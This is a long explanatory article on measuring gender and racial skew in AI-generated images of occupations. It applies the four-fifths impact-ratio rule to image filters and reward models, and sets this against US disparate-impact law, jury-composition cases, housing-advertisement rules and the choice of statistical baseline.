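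Auditors of images face the same choice between ratios and differences once they use a baseline. The truck drivers in the example are 3 points below an 8% baseline, as far below as a set with 47% women is from a 50% baseline, but the truck drivers fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.61 while the other set passes with 0.89. If the auditor instead allowed a difference of 5 points, both sets would pass, as would any set of truck drivers with between 3% and 13% women.

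### Where images really are selected

Some systems do choose among images. They generate candidates and then discard some of them, so there are real selection rates to compare.

Some systems filter images after generating them. In DALL·E 3, classifiers check each image and may block it before the user sees it (OpenAI, *DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes with a safety checker that replaces a suspect image with a black one (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, 2024).

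Other systems generate several images for a prompt, score each with a reward model (a program trained to rate images) and return only the best. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this "best of N" selection among the common uses of reward models.

Suppose a system generates 500 images of women and 500 of men for the prompt "a doctor", and a filter then keeps 60% of the women and 80% of the men.

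- Images of women kept: 300 of 500
- Images of men kept: 400 of 500
- Impact ratio: 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, and this time every number corresponds to one in hiring. The candidate images correspond to applicants and the kept images to hires, and someone with access to the system can count the rejected images. Both selection rates can also rise together. If the company loosened the filter until it kept 90% of each group, the ratio would be 1.0.

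The impact ratio describes the filter separately from the model that feeds it. The next table applies the same filter to three sets of 1,000 candidates:

| Candidates: women, men | Kept: women, men | Women's share before | Women's share after | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500 | 300, 400 | 50% | 42.9% | 0.75 |
| 900, 100 | 540, 80 | 90% | 87.1% | 0.75 |
| 50, 950 | 30, 760 | 5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |

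The filter disadvantages images of women in every row, including the second, where most of the final images still show women. The share ratio doesn't show this disadvantage, but the baseline-adjusted ratio does. Because the candidates are a real pool, their shares can serve as the baseline, which gives a ratio of 0.75 in every row.

A filter can pass the four-fifths rule without making the final images more balanced. If women are 5% of the generated truck drivers and the filter keeps 70% of the women and 70% of the men, its impact ratio is 1.0 and women are still 5% of the images. Filters that each pass the rule can also fail it when applied in sequence. Two filters with impact ratios of 0.85 give a combined ratio of 0.72.

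A low ratio doesn't prove that the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the filter is meant to remove sexual images, and the model produces 200 of them in 500 images of women and 100 in 500 images of men. A perfect filter would keep 60% of the images of women and 80% of the images of men, so the ratio would be 0.75 because of what the model produced. Raghavan and Kim point out that tests comparing selection rates don't measure whether each decision was correct. An auditor could distinguish filter errors from differences in the model's output by checking how often the filter removes harmless images of each group.

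Rankings work slightly differently because the number of places is fixed. Suppose a system generates four candidate images for each of 1,000 requests, 2,000 of women and 2,000 of men, and its reward model picks 400 of the women and 600 of the men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.67. Picking one more woman would mean picking one fewer man, as at an employer with a fixed number of vacancies, but each group's rate is still calculated from its own number of candidates.

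The result of such a test also depends on the filter's cut-off. A filter usually scores each image and removes those on the wrong side of the cut-off. If images of women and men have different score distributions, moving the cut-off changes the impact ratio, so the auditor has to test the cut-off that the company uses.

### What audits of filters have found

The clearest published counts are for training-data filters. These filters determine which images a model learns from, not which ones users see, but they also have an actual pool of images and a pass rate.

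OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a filter that removed sexual and violent images from the training data for DALL·E 2. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The frequencies after filtering were therefore 86% and 94% of the originals, a ratio of 0.91, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The ratio of the reductions, 6% to 14%, is 0.43, which is below it.

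The filter visibly changed the images even though its ratio would pass the four-fifths rule. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the original data produced more men than women, while the version trained on the filtered data produced almost exclusively men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter itself might be biased.

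OpenAI solved this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed too often. In its example, a data set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The pass rates are 50% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. Giving each remaining dog a weight of 2, which is 1 divided by the impact ratio, restores the balance. With weights like these, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original levels.

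*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audits a filter that keeps the 30% of web images that best match their captions, as scored by a model called CLIP. The filter kept 608 of the 2,444 images that the researchers' method labelled female (24.9%) and 847 of the 3,070 labelled male (27.6%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.90.

A second labelling tool, Amazon Rekognition, found 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which gives an impact ratio of 1.421 ÷ 1.639, or 0.87. The filter passes the four-fifths rule with either set of labels, yet it widened an existing gap. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification". They caution that the difference in pass rates may have other causes, such as better captions on some websites.

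Other filters favour women. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a program that scores the aesthetic quality of images. Its strictest published cut-off keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion images. The captions of those images mention women more often than chance would predict, and men less often. The researchers measured this with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of a group's share of the kept images divided by its share of all the images. Subtracting one group's value from another's and undoing the logarithm gives their impact ratio.

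The closest evidence on filters for a model's output comes from Leu and colleagues. They tested three classifiers for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, including the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, on photographs that contained nothing unsuitable. All three wrongly flagged photographs of women more often than photographs of men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, for a classifier supplied with a large public data set.

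That classifier flagged about 7.5% of the photographs in the collection, so the rate for men was below 7.5% and the rate for women was at least three times as high. The ratio of pass rates is still about 0.81 or 0.82, so even this filter would narrowly satisfy the four-fifths rule. An auditor concerned about the removal of harmless pictures of women would do better to compare the rates of wrongful removal.

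Research on rankings has found biased scores but has not yet established the selection rates they would produce. Like the agility test in the earlier hiring example, a score for image quality can favour one group even though it is neutral on its face. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited one feature at a time in 100 photographs of faces and scored the 16,000 resulting images. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the score. One of them, PickScore, also gave higher scores to faces that looked younger or wore lipstick.

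Those scores were for "a photo of a face", and the pattern changes when the prompt names an occupation. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tend to score male faces higher for occupations where most US workers are men, and female faces higher where most are women. Choosing the highest-scoring of several images would then tend to raise the share of men in images of truck drivers and of women in images of nurses. The pattern isn't symmetrical, because the models also scored male faces higher for many occupations where most workers are women. How much this changes the final images depends on how many candidates the system generates and how far apart their scores are.

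The four-fifths rule doesn't fit systems that use a reward model to alter an image instead of choosing among several. In experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, the software repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the image's score. With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the images that first showed a person who looked Asian, Black or Latino ended up showing someone who looked white. The software rejected no images, and the apparent group of the person shown could change along the way, so there was no fixed set of applicants from each group.

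None of these audits gives pass rates for a generator's candidate images of nurses or truck drivers. Calculating those rates requires the rejected images as well as the kept ones. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can save each picture before the safety checker runs. An outside auditor of DALL·E 3 sees only the pictures that its classifiers let through, so only OpenAI could supply counts of all the candidates.

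## What US law uses the ratio for, and how it tests composition

When the ratio in a hiring dispute is below 0.8, the parties argue about whether the employer has a good reason for the gap. US courts have also decided cases in which they knew who was on a jury list or payroll but had no count of applicants. Those cases are much closer to a set of generated images, and courts use other calculations for them.

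### After a low ratio

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. The Supreme Court first applied it to a neutral practice with unequal effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In an earlier case over similar tests, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and the company lost.

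Congress wrote this kind of claim into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out its three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

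Suppose the trucking company in the earlier example, which hired 5 of 20 women and 95 of 190 men, rejected most of the women because they couldn't lift a 40 kg crate. The women would cite the lifting test and the impact ratio of 0.5. The company might answer that its drivers load their own freight. The women could then show that no crate on its routes weighs more than 25 kg, so a lighter test would find equally capable drivers and reject fewer women. The ratio is relevant only to the women's first claim, because the later arguments are about how much the crates weigh.

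Even at the first step, courts don't rely much on the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim note that the Supreme Court described it in 1988 as no more than a "rule of thumb", and that federal appeals courts have refused to treat it as the legal test. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear an employer, and a ratio below 0.8 has gotten some claims past the first step but not others, particularly when the numbers were small.

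The rule mattered more to the agencies that wrote it. They required employers to validate a hiring test, by producing technical evidence that it was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep their ratios above 0.8.

### Critics of the borrowed ratio

Raghavan and Kim object that the rule ignores sample size. In their example, one firm hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, and a smaller firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact on men instead.

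Courts therefore ask how easily chance could have produced a gap. They often measure the gap in standard deviations, which describe how far results typically vary from their average by chance. A common test for comparing two rates puts the smaller firm's gap at about 0.5 standard deviations and the larger firm's at about 1.6. Courts usually look for about two, so even the larger firm's figures would be weak evidence on their own.

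Raghavan and Kim are also concerned about when people apply the test. A court reviews decisions that an employer has already made, and often knows little beyond who applied and who succeeded. A developer can use the same ratio as a target while building a model, which creates an incentive to improve the score without improving the model's decisions. Raghavan and Kim argue that developers should run more thorough tests because they have information that a court lacks. Runway's researchers used 0.8 as a target when they retrained their image models.

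Watkins and colleagues object to the name as well as the number. Computer scientists call their formula "disparate impact", which is also the name of a body of law and of a court's finding under that law. Someone who calculates the ratio may think they have reproduced the legal analysis, even though they have skipped most of the decisions it requires.

One of those decisions is which population to compare the workforce with. Watkins and colleagues imagine a fire department that recruits from all of New York City for stations in Brooklyn. A statistician could compare its firefighters with the residents of the city or of the borough, and some real claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. The statistician must also choose a significance test, and two respectable tests sometimes give different results. If the gap is significant, the lawyers turn to the employer's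 justification and to possible alternatives. If the employer adopts one of the alternatives, the analysis starts again.

The formula also requires one outcome to be the good one. In hiring, that outcome is getting the job, but with images it may not be clear which outcome is good. For example, TikTok's prompts include "a thief", and a group that rarely appears in those images hasn't lost anything.

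Both critiques conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Watkins and colleagues go further and call the computer scientists' formula irrelevant to such a finding. That is too strong for hiring data, because a low ratio did get claims past the first step in some cases. But it is fair for a ratio calculated from image shares, which the courts in those cases did not consider.

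### Four million job applications

Researchers can still learn a lot from the rule when they apply it to the kind of data it was written for. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play online games. Its models label each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers typically reject people in the second category.

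Together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, and no group's ratio was below 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar result earlier.

US guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions one at a time. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was at least 1.96 standard deviations. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Hundreds of tests will produce a few significant gaps by chance, and after a correction for this, the figure was 10.6%.

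The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact after the correction, and those positions received 14.7% of applications from this group. Only about 40% of applicants in the data reported their race, so the rates could differ for the rest.

These results concern the first step of a legal claim. To build each model, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people already in the role, which an employer might cite as evidence that the screening was job-related. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict job performance.

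### The rule in 2026

The four-fifths rule has never governed image generators. The Uniform Guidelines cover tests and other procedures "used as a basis for any employment decision", and generating a picture of a nurse isn't an employment decision. Repealing the guidelines therefore changes nothing for developers of image generators, although it weakens the argument that 0.8 has official backing.

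The federal government is now withdrawing the guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. The office argued that employers who face liability for unequal results, regardless of their likely intent, will hire by race to equalize those results. The office accepts that Title VII allows disparate-impact claims, but only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

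The opinion also interprets all three steps in the employer's favour. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap. They would also need specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well. The office advises the executive branch, and its opinions don't bind courts.

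OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) deleted that department's copy of the guidelines, effective October 26, along with other rules for government contractors. Neither change affects the EEOC's copy.

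The EEOC plans to rescind that one too. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The agency has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths sentence would remain in its regulations for now.

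Rescission wouldn't abolish disparate-impact claims, because Congress put them in the statute. The EEOC acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims, and that employers would lose an officially approved method of defending their tests. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio.

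### Comparing a share with a population

Like a set of generated images, a list of people called for jury service has no applicants, but a court can count the members of each group on it. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court had to decide whether such a list was evidence of discrimination.

Rodrigo Partida, convicted of a crime in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, but 39% (339) of the 870 people it had summoned for grand jury service over 11 years.

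The Court asked how likely this was if the county had drawn names at random from the population. With *n* people summoned and a population share of *p*, the calculation is:

- Expected number: *n* × *p* = 870 × 0.791 = 688
- Standard deviation: √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12
- Distance from the expected number: (688 − 339) ÷ 12 = 29 standard deviations

The Court observed that a social scientist would doubt the drawing was random once the gap exceeded two or three standard deviations. It put the probability of a gap as large as the one in this case arising by chance at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

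Dissenting justices objected that many residents weren't eligible to serve. The majority replied that Mexican Americans were still 65% of the residents over 25 who had some schooling. With 65% as the baseline, the distance falls to 16 standard deviations, which is far too large to be due to chance. The burden then shifted to Texas to explain the figures. It offered no testimony from the commissioners who had picked the names, and Partida won.

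An auditor can use the same formula for images, with the workforce shares from the earlier example (8% women among truck drivers and 87% among nurses) or with equal shares:

| 100 images of | Baseline: women | Expected women | Women shown | Distance in standard deviations | Baseline-adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 8% | 8 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| Truck drivers | 50% | 50 | 5 | 9.0 | 0.05 |
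| Nurses | 87% | 87 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Nurses | 50% | 50 | 90 | 8.0 | 0.11 |

All four ratios are below 0.8. Under the *Castaneda* method, only the comparisons with equal shares give reason to doubt that the gap is due to chance.

The arithmetic suits an image generator better than it suited Hidalgo County, because each new random seed is a separate draw with fixed probabilities. But the inference is weaker, because no law or engineering principle requires an image model to draw people at random from the workforce. A fair jury system is supposed to draw on the whole eligible community, so a large departure calls for an explanation. For an image model, a large departure shows that its long-run share differs from the baseline, and the auditor still has to argue that the two should match.

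### The dispute over the baseline

The general population is a poor comparison for a job that requires qualifications. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided later in 1977, the federal government accused a school district in the suburbs of St Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. In the 1973–74 school year, 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers (1.8%) were Black.

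The trial court had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, only about 2% of whom were Black, and had seen no problem. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and said the teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. The government included the city of St Louis in that market. The school district wanted the city left out, arguing that its schools' policy of trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black distorted the figures.

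Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. The Court worked out what each side's labour market would imply:

| Labour market | Black share of teachers | Expected hires | Actual hires | Distance in standard deviations | Baseline-adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | More than 6 | 0.21 |
| St Louis County only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | Less than 2 | 0.64 |

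The Court did not calculate the baseline-adjusted ratios. They would fall below the 0.8 threshold with either labour market, whereas the Court's method gives strong evidence of discrimination with one market and little with the other. The justices didn't choose between the markets, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide, among other questions, how far the city's policy had drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs.

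Auditors of images must also choose a comparison population, but they have less to guide them because an image model doesn't recruit teachers from any particular place. The parties in *Hazelwood* could argue about where teachers lived and which jobs they would take.

### Absolute and comparative disparity

Jury cases also use two simpler measures. Absolute disparity is the group's share of the population minus its share of the jury pool, in percentage points. Comparative disparity is that difference divided by the group's share of the population.

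| Case | Group | Share of population | Share of jury pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) | Mexican Americans | 79.1% | 39% | 40.1 points | 51% |
| *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) | Women | 54% | 14.5% | 39.5 points | 73% |
| *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010) | Black residents | 7.28% | 6% | 1.28 points | 18% |

In the first two cases the gap is large by either measure. *Berghuis* is harder because the group is small. The Supreme Court said both measures can mislead then, and it declined to choose between them. Michigan had asked it to require an absolute disparity of more than 10 points. Under that rule, the county could have excluded every Black resident without reaching the limit, since the largest possible disparity was 7.28 points.

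Comparative disparity is closely related to tests already used on images. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the group's share to its baseline share, so a comparative disparity of 20% means the group has four-fifths of its expected share. TikTok's rule lets a group's share fall no more than 20% below its target, which limits comparative disparity to 20%. The jury pool in *Berghuis* would have passed that rule with a comparative disparity of 18%, and the truck driver images would fail it against an 8% baseline, with 37.5%.

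Besides a disparity, *Duren* requires the defendant in a jury case to show that the way the court assembles its juries systematically excludes the group. Missouri let women opt out of jury service on request, and Duren could trace the shortfall largely to that exemption. Smith blamed several features of the Michigan county's system but couldn't show that they had caused the shortfall, so he lost.

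The nearest official precedent for applying an 80% threshold to composition comes from government contracting. Until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the Department of Labor required many contractors to compare the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their availability, meaning their share of the qualified people within reach. One accepted method was to flag any share below 80% of availability. For example, if women made up 8% of available truck drivers but only 5% of a company's drivers, the company's share was 62.5% of availability and fell short. The company then had to set a goal for future hiring, but the shortfall didn't count as a finding of discrimination.

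Construction contractors instead had a fixed goal of having women work 6.9% of the hours in every trade. The department set that goal in 1978 and never changed it.

### The limit set by *Wards Cove*

In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court limited what Title VII plaintiffs can prove from a workforce's composition alone. Most of the production-line workers at a group of Alaskan salmon canneries were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most employees in the better-paid jobs were white. In his dissent, Justice Stevens cited a cannery that hired 443 machinists and boat crew members between 1971 and 1980, only three of whom were not white.

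An appeals court had accepted the difference in composition between the two kinds of job as enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that many production-line workers had never sought the other jobs or weren't qualified for them, and that many qualified people didn't work at a cannery. It said the proper comparison was between the people who held the better-paid jobs and the qualified people available to fill them.

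The majority also required the workers to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the gap. Otherwise, it reasoned, employers could protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas. In 1991, Congress made employers prove their business justification, overturning another part of the decision, but it kept the requirement to identify a practice. The statute makes an exception for cases where the parts of an employer's decision process can't be separated for analysis.

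Under *Wards Cove*, a set of truck driver images with 5% women would prove very little. The auditor would have to find the part of the system responsible for the skew and measure its effect. OpenAI came closer to doing this when it compared GLIDE with and without the training-data filter.

### People in housing advertisements

US regulators did address the demographics of people in pictures in one setting, housing advertisements. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, and it now also covers sex, disability and families with children. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published guidance on complying, including a passage on human models at section 109.30 of title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

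Under HUD's guidance, any models in an advertising campaign were to be recognisable as "reasonably representing majority and minority groups in the metropolitan area", and to include both sexes and, where appropriate, families with children. Advertisers were to show them in an "equal social setting", so casting white models as tenants and Black models as doormen wouldn't satisfy the guidance. HUD gave no ratio or pass mark for comparing the models with the local population. When it investigated a complaint, it treated following the guidance as evidence of compliance.

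*Ragin v. New York Times* (1991) tested the statute itself. A fair-housing organisation and four Black New Yorkers who had been looking for housing sued the newspaper over its property advertisements. They alleged that almost none of the thousands of models in the advertisements over 20 years were Black, and that the few who were Black mostly appeared as building staff, entertainers or athletes rather than as potential customers.

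The federal appeals court in New York allowed the case to go ahead. It held that the test was whether an ordinary reader would take an advertisement to express a racial preference. The newspaper argued that the ruling would force it to impose quotas. The court replied that disputes over quotas mostly concern jobs and education, where institutions choose among people on merit. It called advertising a "make-up-your-own world", in which the creator chooses the setting, the weather and the people to convey a message.

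Generated images resemble that description more than a hiring round, but the test depends on the message readers receive and doesn't specify what share of the models should be Black. Courts also disagreed about which pictures to count. Later in 1991, in *Housing Opportunities Made Equal v. Cincinnati Enquirer*, another federal appeals court refused to hold a newspaper responsible for the combined effect of all-white pictures from separate advertisers, though it accepted that one advertiser's long campaign might violate the law.

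HUD removed section 109.30 from its regulations in 1996. In 2025 it proposed repealing a narrower rule, which required marketing under some federal housing programmes to include majority and minority groups and both sexes in any advertising that depicted people. The statute still bans advertisements that indicate a preference, and it makes no exception for pictures generated by software. A landlord who advertised flats with a long series of generated white tenants could therefore face the same kind of claim as one who had hired white models.

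## Choosing the baseline: equal shares, the workforce or something else

HUD pointed advertisers to the people of the metropolitan area, and in *Hazelwood* the Supreme Court pointed to qualified teachers in the labour market. Auditors of image generators have to choose a baseline for themselves, and researchers have mainly used five:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Where the figures come from |
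|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (parity) | Does the model show each group equally often? | No data needed |
| The occupation's workforce | Do the figures look like the people who do this job? | Labour statistics |
| The general population | Do the figures look like the public? | A census |
| The training data | Did the model add to the skew in the pictures it learned from? | A search of the training set |
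| Image search | Is the generator more skewed than a search engine? | Search results for the same words |

### Opposite verdicts on the same images

The choice of baseline matters most for jobs where nearly all workers are of one sex. In 2025, women made up 87.3% of registered nurses and 7.7% of truck drivers in the United States, according to *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics table based on a household survey.

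The next table tests three hypothetical sets of images for each job, with these shares rounded to 87% and 8%. The ratios are baseline-adjusted, so they compare the odds of seeing a woman in the images with the odds in the baseline.

| Images | Women's share | Ratio against parity | Ratio against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, half women | 50% | 1.00, pass | 0.15, fail |
| Nurses, same as the workforce | 87% | 0.15, fail | 1.00, pass |
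| Nurses, in between | 70% | 0.43, fail | 0.35, fail |
| Truck drivers, half women | 50% | 1.00, pass | 0.09, fail |
| Truck drivers, same as the workforce | 8% | 0.09, fail | 1.00, pass |
| Truck drivers, in between | 30% | 0.43, fail | 0.20, fail |

(With the unrounded shares, 0.09 becomes 0.08 and 0.15 stays the same.)

If generated images of nurses perfectly match either equal shares or the workforce, their ratio against the other baseline is only 0.15. For any share of women between 50% and 87%, the two ratios multiply to 0.15, so a developer can raise one only by lowering the other. A compromise that made them equal would put both at 0.39, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

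A set of images can pass the four-fifths rule against both equal shares and the workforce only if women make up between about 39% and 61% of the workforce. In 2025, women were 41.7% of physicians outside surgery, emergency medicine and radiology, so a set of 100 images of these physicians would pass both tests if it showed 45, 46 or 47 women. No set of images of surgeons could pass both, because women were only 25.9% of surgeons.

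### Equal shares

An auditor who chooses parity needs no outside data, and the target is the same in every country and year. With two genders, it is also easy to state.

For race, the equal-shares target depends on the auditor's list of categories. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, sorted faces into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Equal shares would give each group 14.3%, so the Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups would total 43%. Mucher and colleagues used White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, plus a category for everyone else. Without that last category, equal shares would give Asian figures 25%. A set of images with 33% Asian figures would therefore fall below the target under the first list and exceed it under the second.

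Equal shares can also be confused with statistical parity, which in machine learning means that an outcome doesn't depend on a person's group. In hiring, statistical parity means equal selection rates, which the hospital in the earlier example had even though 90 of its 100 new nurses were women. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) defines fairness as statistical parity but then counts any departure from equal representation as bias. An auditor who wants equal shares of images needs a separate argument for them.

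### Matching a prompt to a workforce

The workforce baseline looks more objective because it comes from official statistics. But the auditor first has to match the words of the prompt to an official job title, and the match is often loose. The bureau's row for truck drivers, for instance, also includes driver/sales workers, who deliver goods and sell them along a route. A picture of "a nurse" could belong to any of several rows:

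| Official title | Women | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 70.6% | 16.0% |
| Nurse practitioners | 90.5% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 89.9% | 59.1% | 28.6% |
| Nursing assistants | 86.9% | 50.7% | 39.3% |

The choice of row hardly affects the baseline for women but greatly changes it for Black nurses. If 16% of the figures in a set of nurse images look Black, the ratio is 1.0 against registered nurses and 0.48 against practical and vocational nurses.

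*Newer Is Not Fairer*, a 2026 paper by Gupta and Brown, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with labour statistics, but some of its occupations did not match the bureau's categories. The bureau counts janitors (about 29% women in the paper's figures) separately from maids and housekeepers (about 89%), so the paper used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner". The same calculation with the bureau's 2025 figures gives 55%. "Babysitter" has no official category, so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers. For "scientist" they used a broad group that is 48% women, but they estimate that women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

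Small occupations may have no workforce baseline. The bureau withholds percentages for any occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers, which in 2025 included floral designers, with 49,000. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked Midjourney for one portrait in each of 67 occupations and got a woman in 11. They could find a published workforce share for only eight of the 11, because the bureau withheld the figures for florists and models and has no category for cheerleaders.

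Shares for occupations just above the cut-off can be unreliable. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives women's share of judges as 34%, which it attributes to the 2023 table. In the 2025 table, women are 50.5% of about 57,000 judges and other judicial workers. Images with 34% women would have a ratio of 1.0 against the earlier figure and 0.50 against the later one. The profession is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. The Institute for Women's Policy Research cautions in *Numbers Matter* (2026) that comparisons between years are imprecise for occupations with fewer than 50,000 women, because the survey's sample is fairly small. The 2025 averages also leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

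Some published shares make the ratio useless. The 2025 table puts women at 0.0% of 121,000 bricklayers and stonemasons, and at 100.0% of skincare specialists. Women do lay bricks, but the survey found too few to register. With a baseline of zero, a single picture of a female bricklayer makes the ratio 0, the worst possible result. A difference in percentage points still works. If 2% of the bricklayers in the images are women, the images are 2 points from the baseline.

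### Overlapping race categories

The bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic truck driver also appears in the figures for White, Black or another race. In 2025, truck drivers were 72.1% White, 20.2% Black, 4.5% Asian and 25.8% Hispanic, which adds up to 122.6%.

Image classifiers usually give each figure one label. Mucher and colleagues, for instance, told theirs to choose exactly one category, with Hispanic as an alternative to White. The shares for these labels add up to 100%, so an auditor can't compare them directly with the bureau's columns, which overlap. The auditor would need the share of truck drivers who are White and not Hispanic, but can only tell from the columns that it is between 46.3% (if every Hispanic driver is White) and 72.1% (if no Hispanic driver is).

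Suppose 60% of the figures in a set of truck driver images look White. The set has too many White drivers against a baseline of 46.3% (a ratio of 0.57) and too few against a baseline of 72.1% (a ratio of 0.58). More detailed data could narrow the range, but the auditor would still be comparing how workers described themselves with how a classifier labels generated faces.

### US figures for a worldwide product

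All these figures describe the United States, but companies offer the same image generator in many countries. Naik and Nushi also used US statistics, and noted that the shares may differ elsewhere. An auditor could use statistics from each user's country, but the prompt "a nurse" doesn't include a country, and a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion may have no access to its user's location.

Naik and Nushi asked two models for everyday scenes such as weddings, meals and parks, with and without naming a country. For most situations, the pictures without a country were most like those for countries such as the United States and Germany. Pictures of Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the least similar, so the default pictures don't reflect a world average. A US baseline may therefore fit the models' default output better than it fits the people who use them.

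### What comparisons with the workforce have found

Some gaps are too large for a better baseline to remove. Gupta and Brown used four models to generate 8,000 images, 100 per model for each of 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by 27.1 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 27.6 for version 2.1, 31.2 for SDXL and 20.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

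The gaps were larger in the ten occupations that women have historically dominated, averaging between 26.0 and 45.9 points depending on the model. Men appeared in 57.6% of the images of those occupations. Women are 92% of hair stylists, for example, but only 31% of the hair stylists that SDXL generated.

For nurses, the models' results fall between the two baselines, so the choice of baseline changes which model looks best:

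| Model | Women among nurse images | Ratio against parity | Ratio against an 87% workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65% | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| SDXL | 60% | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 58% | 0.72 | 0.21 |

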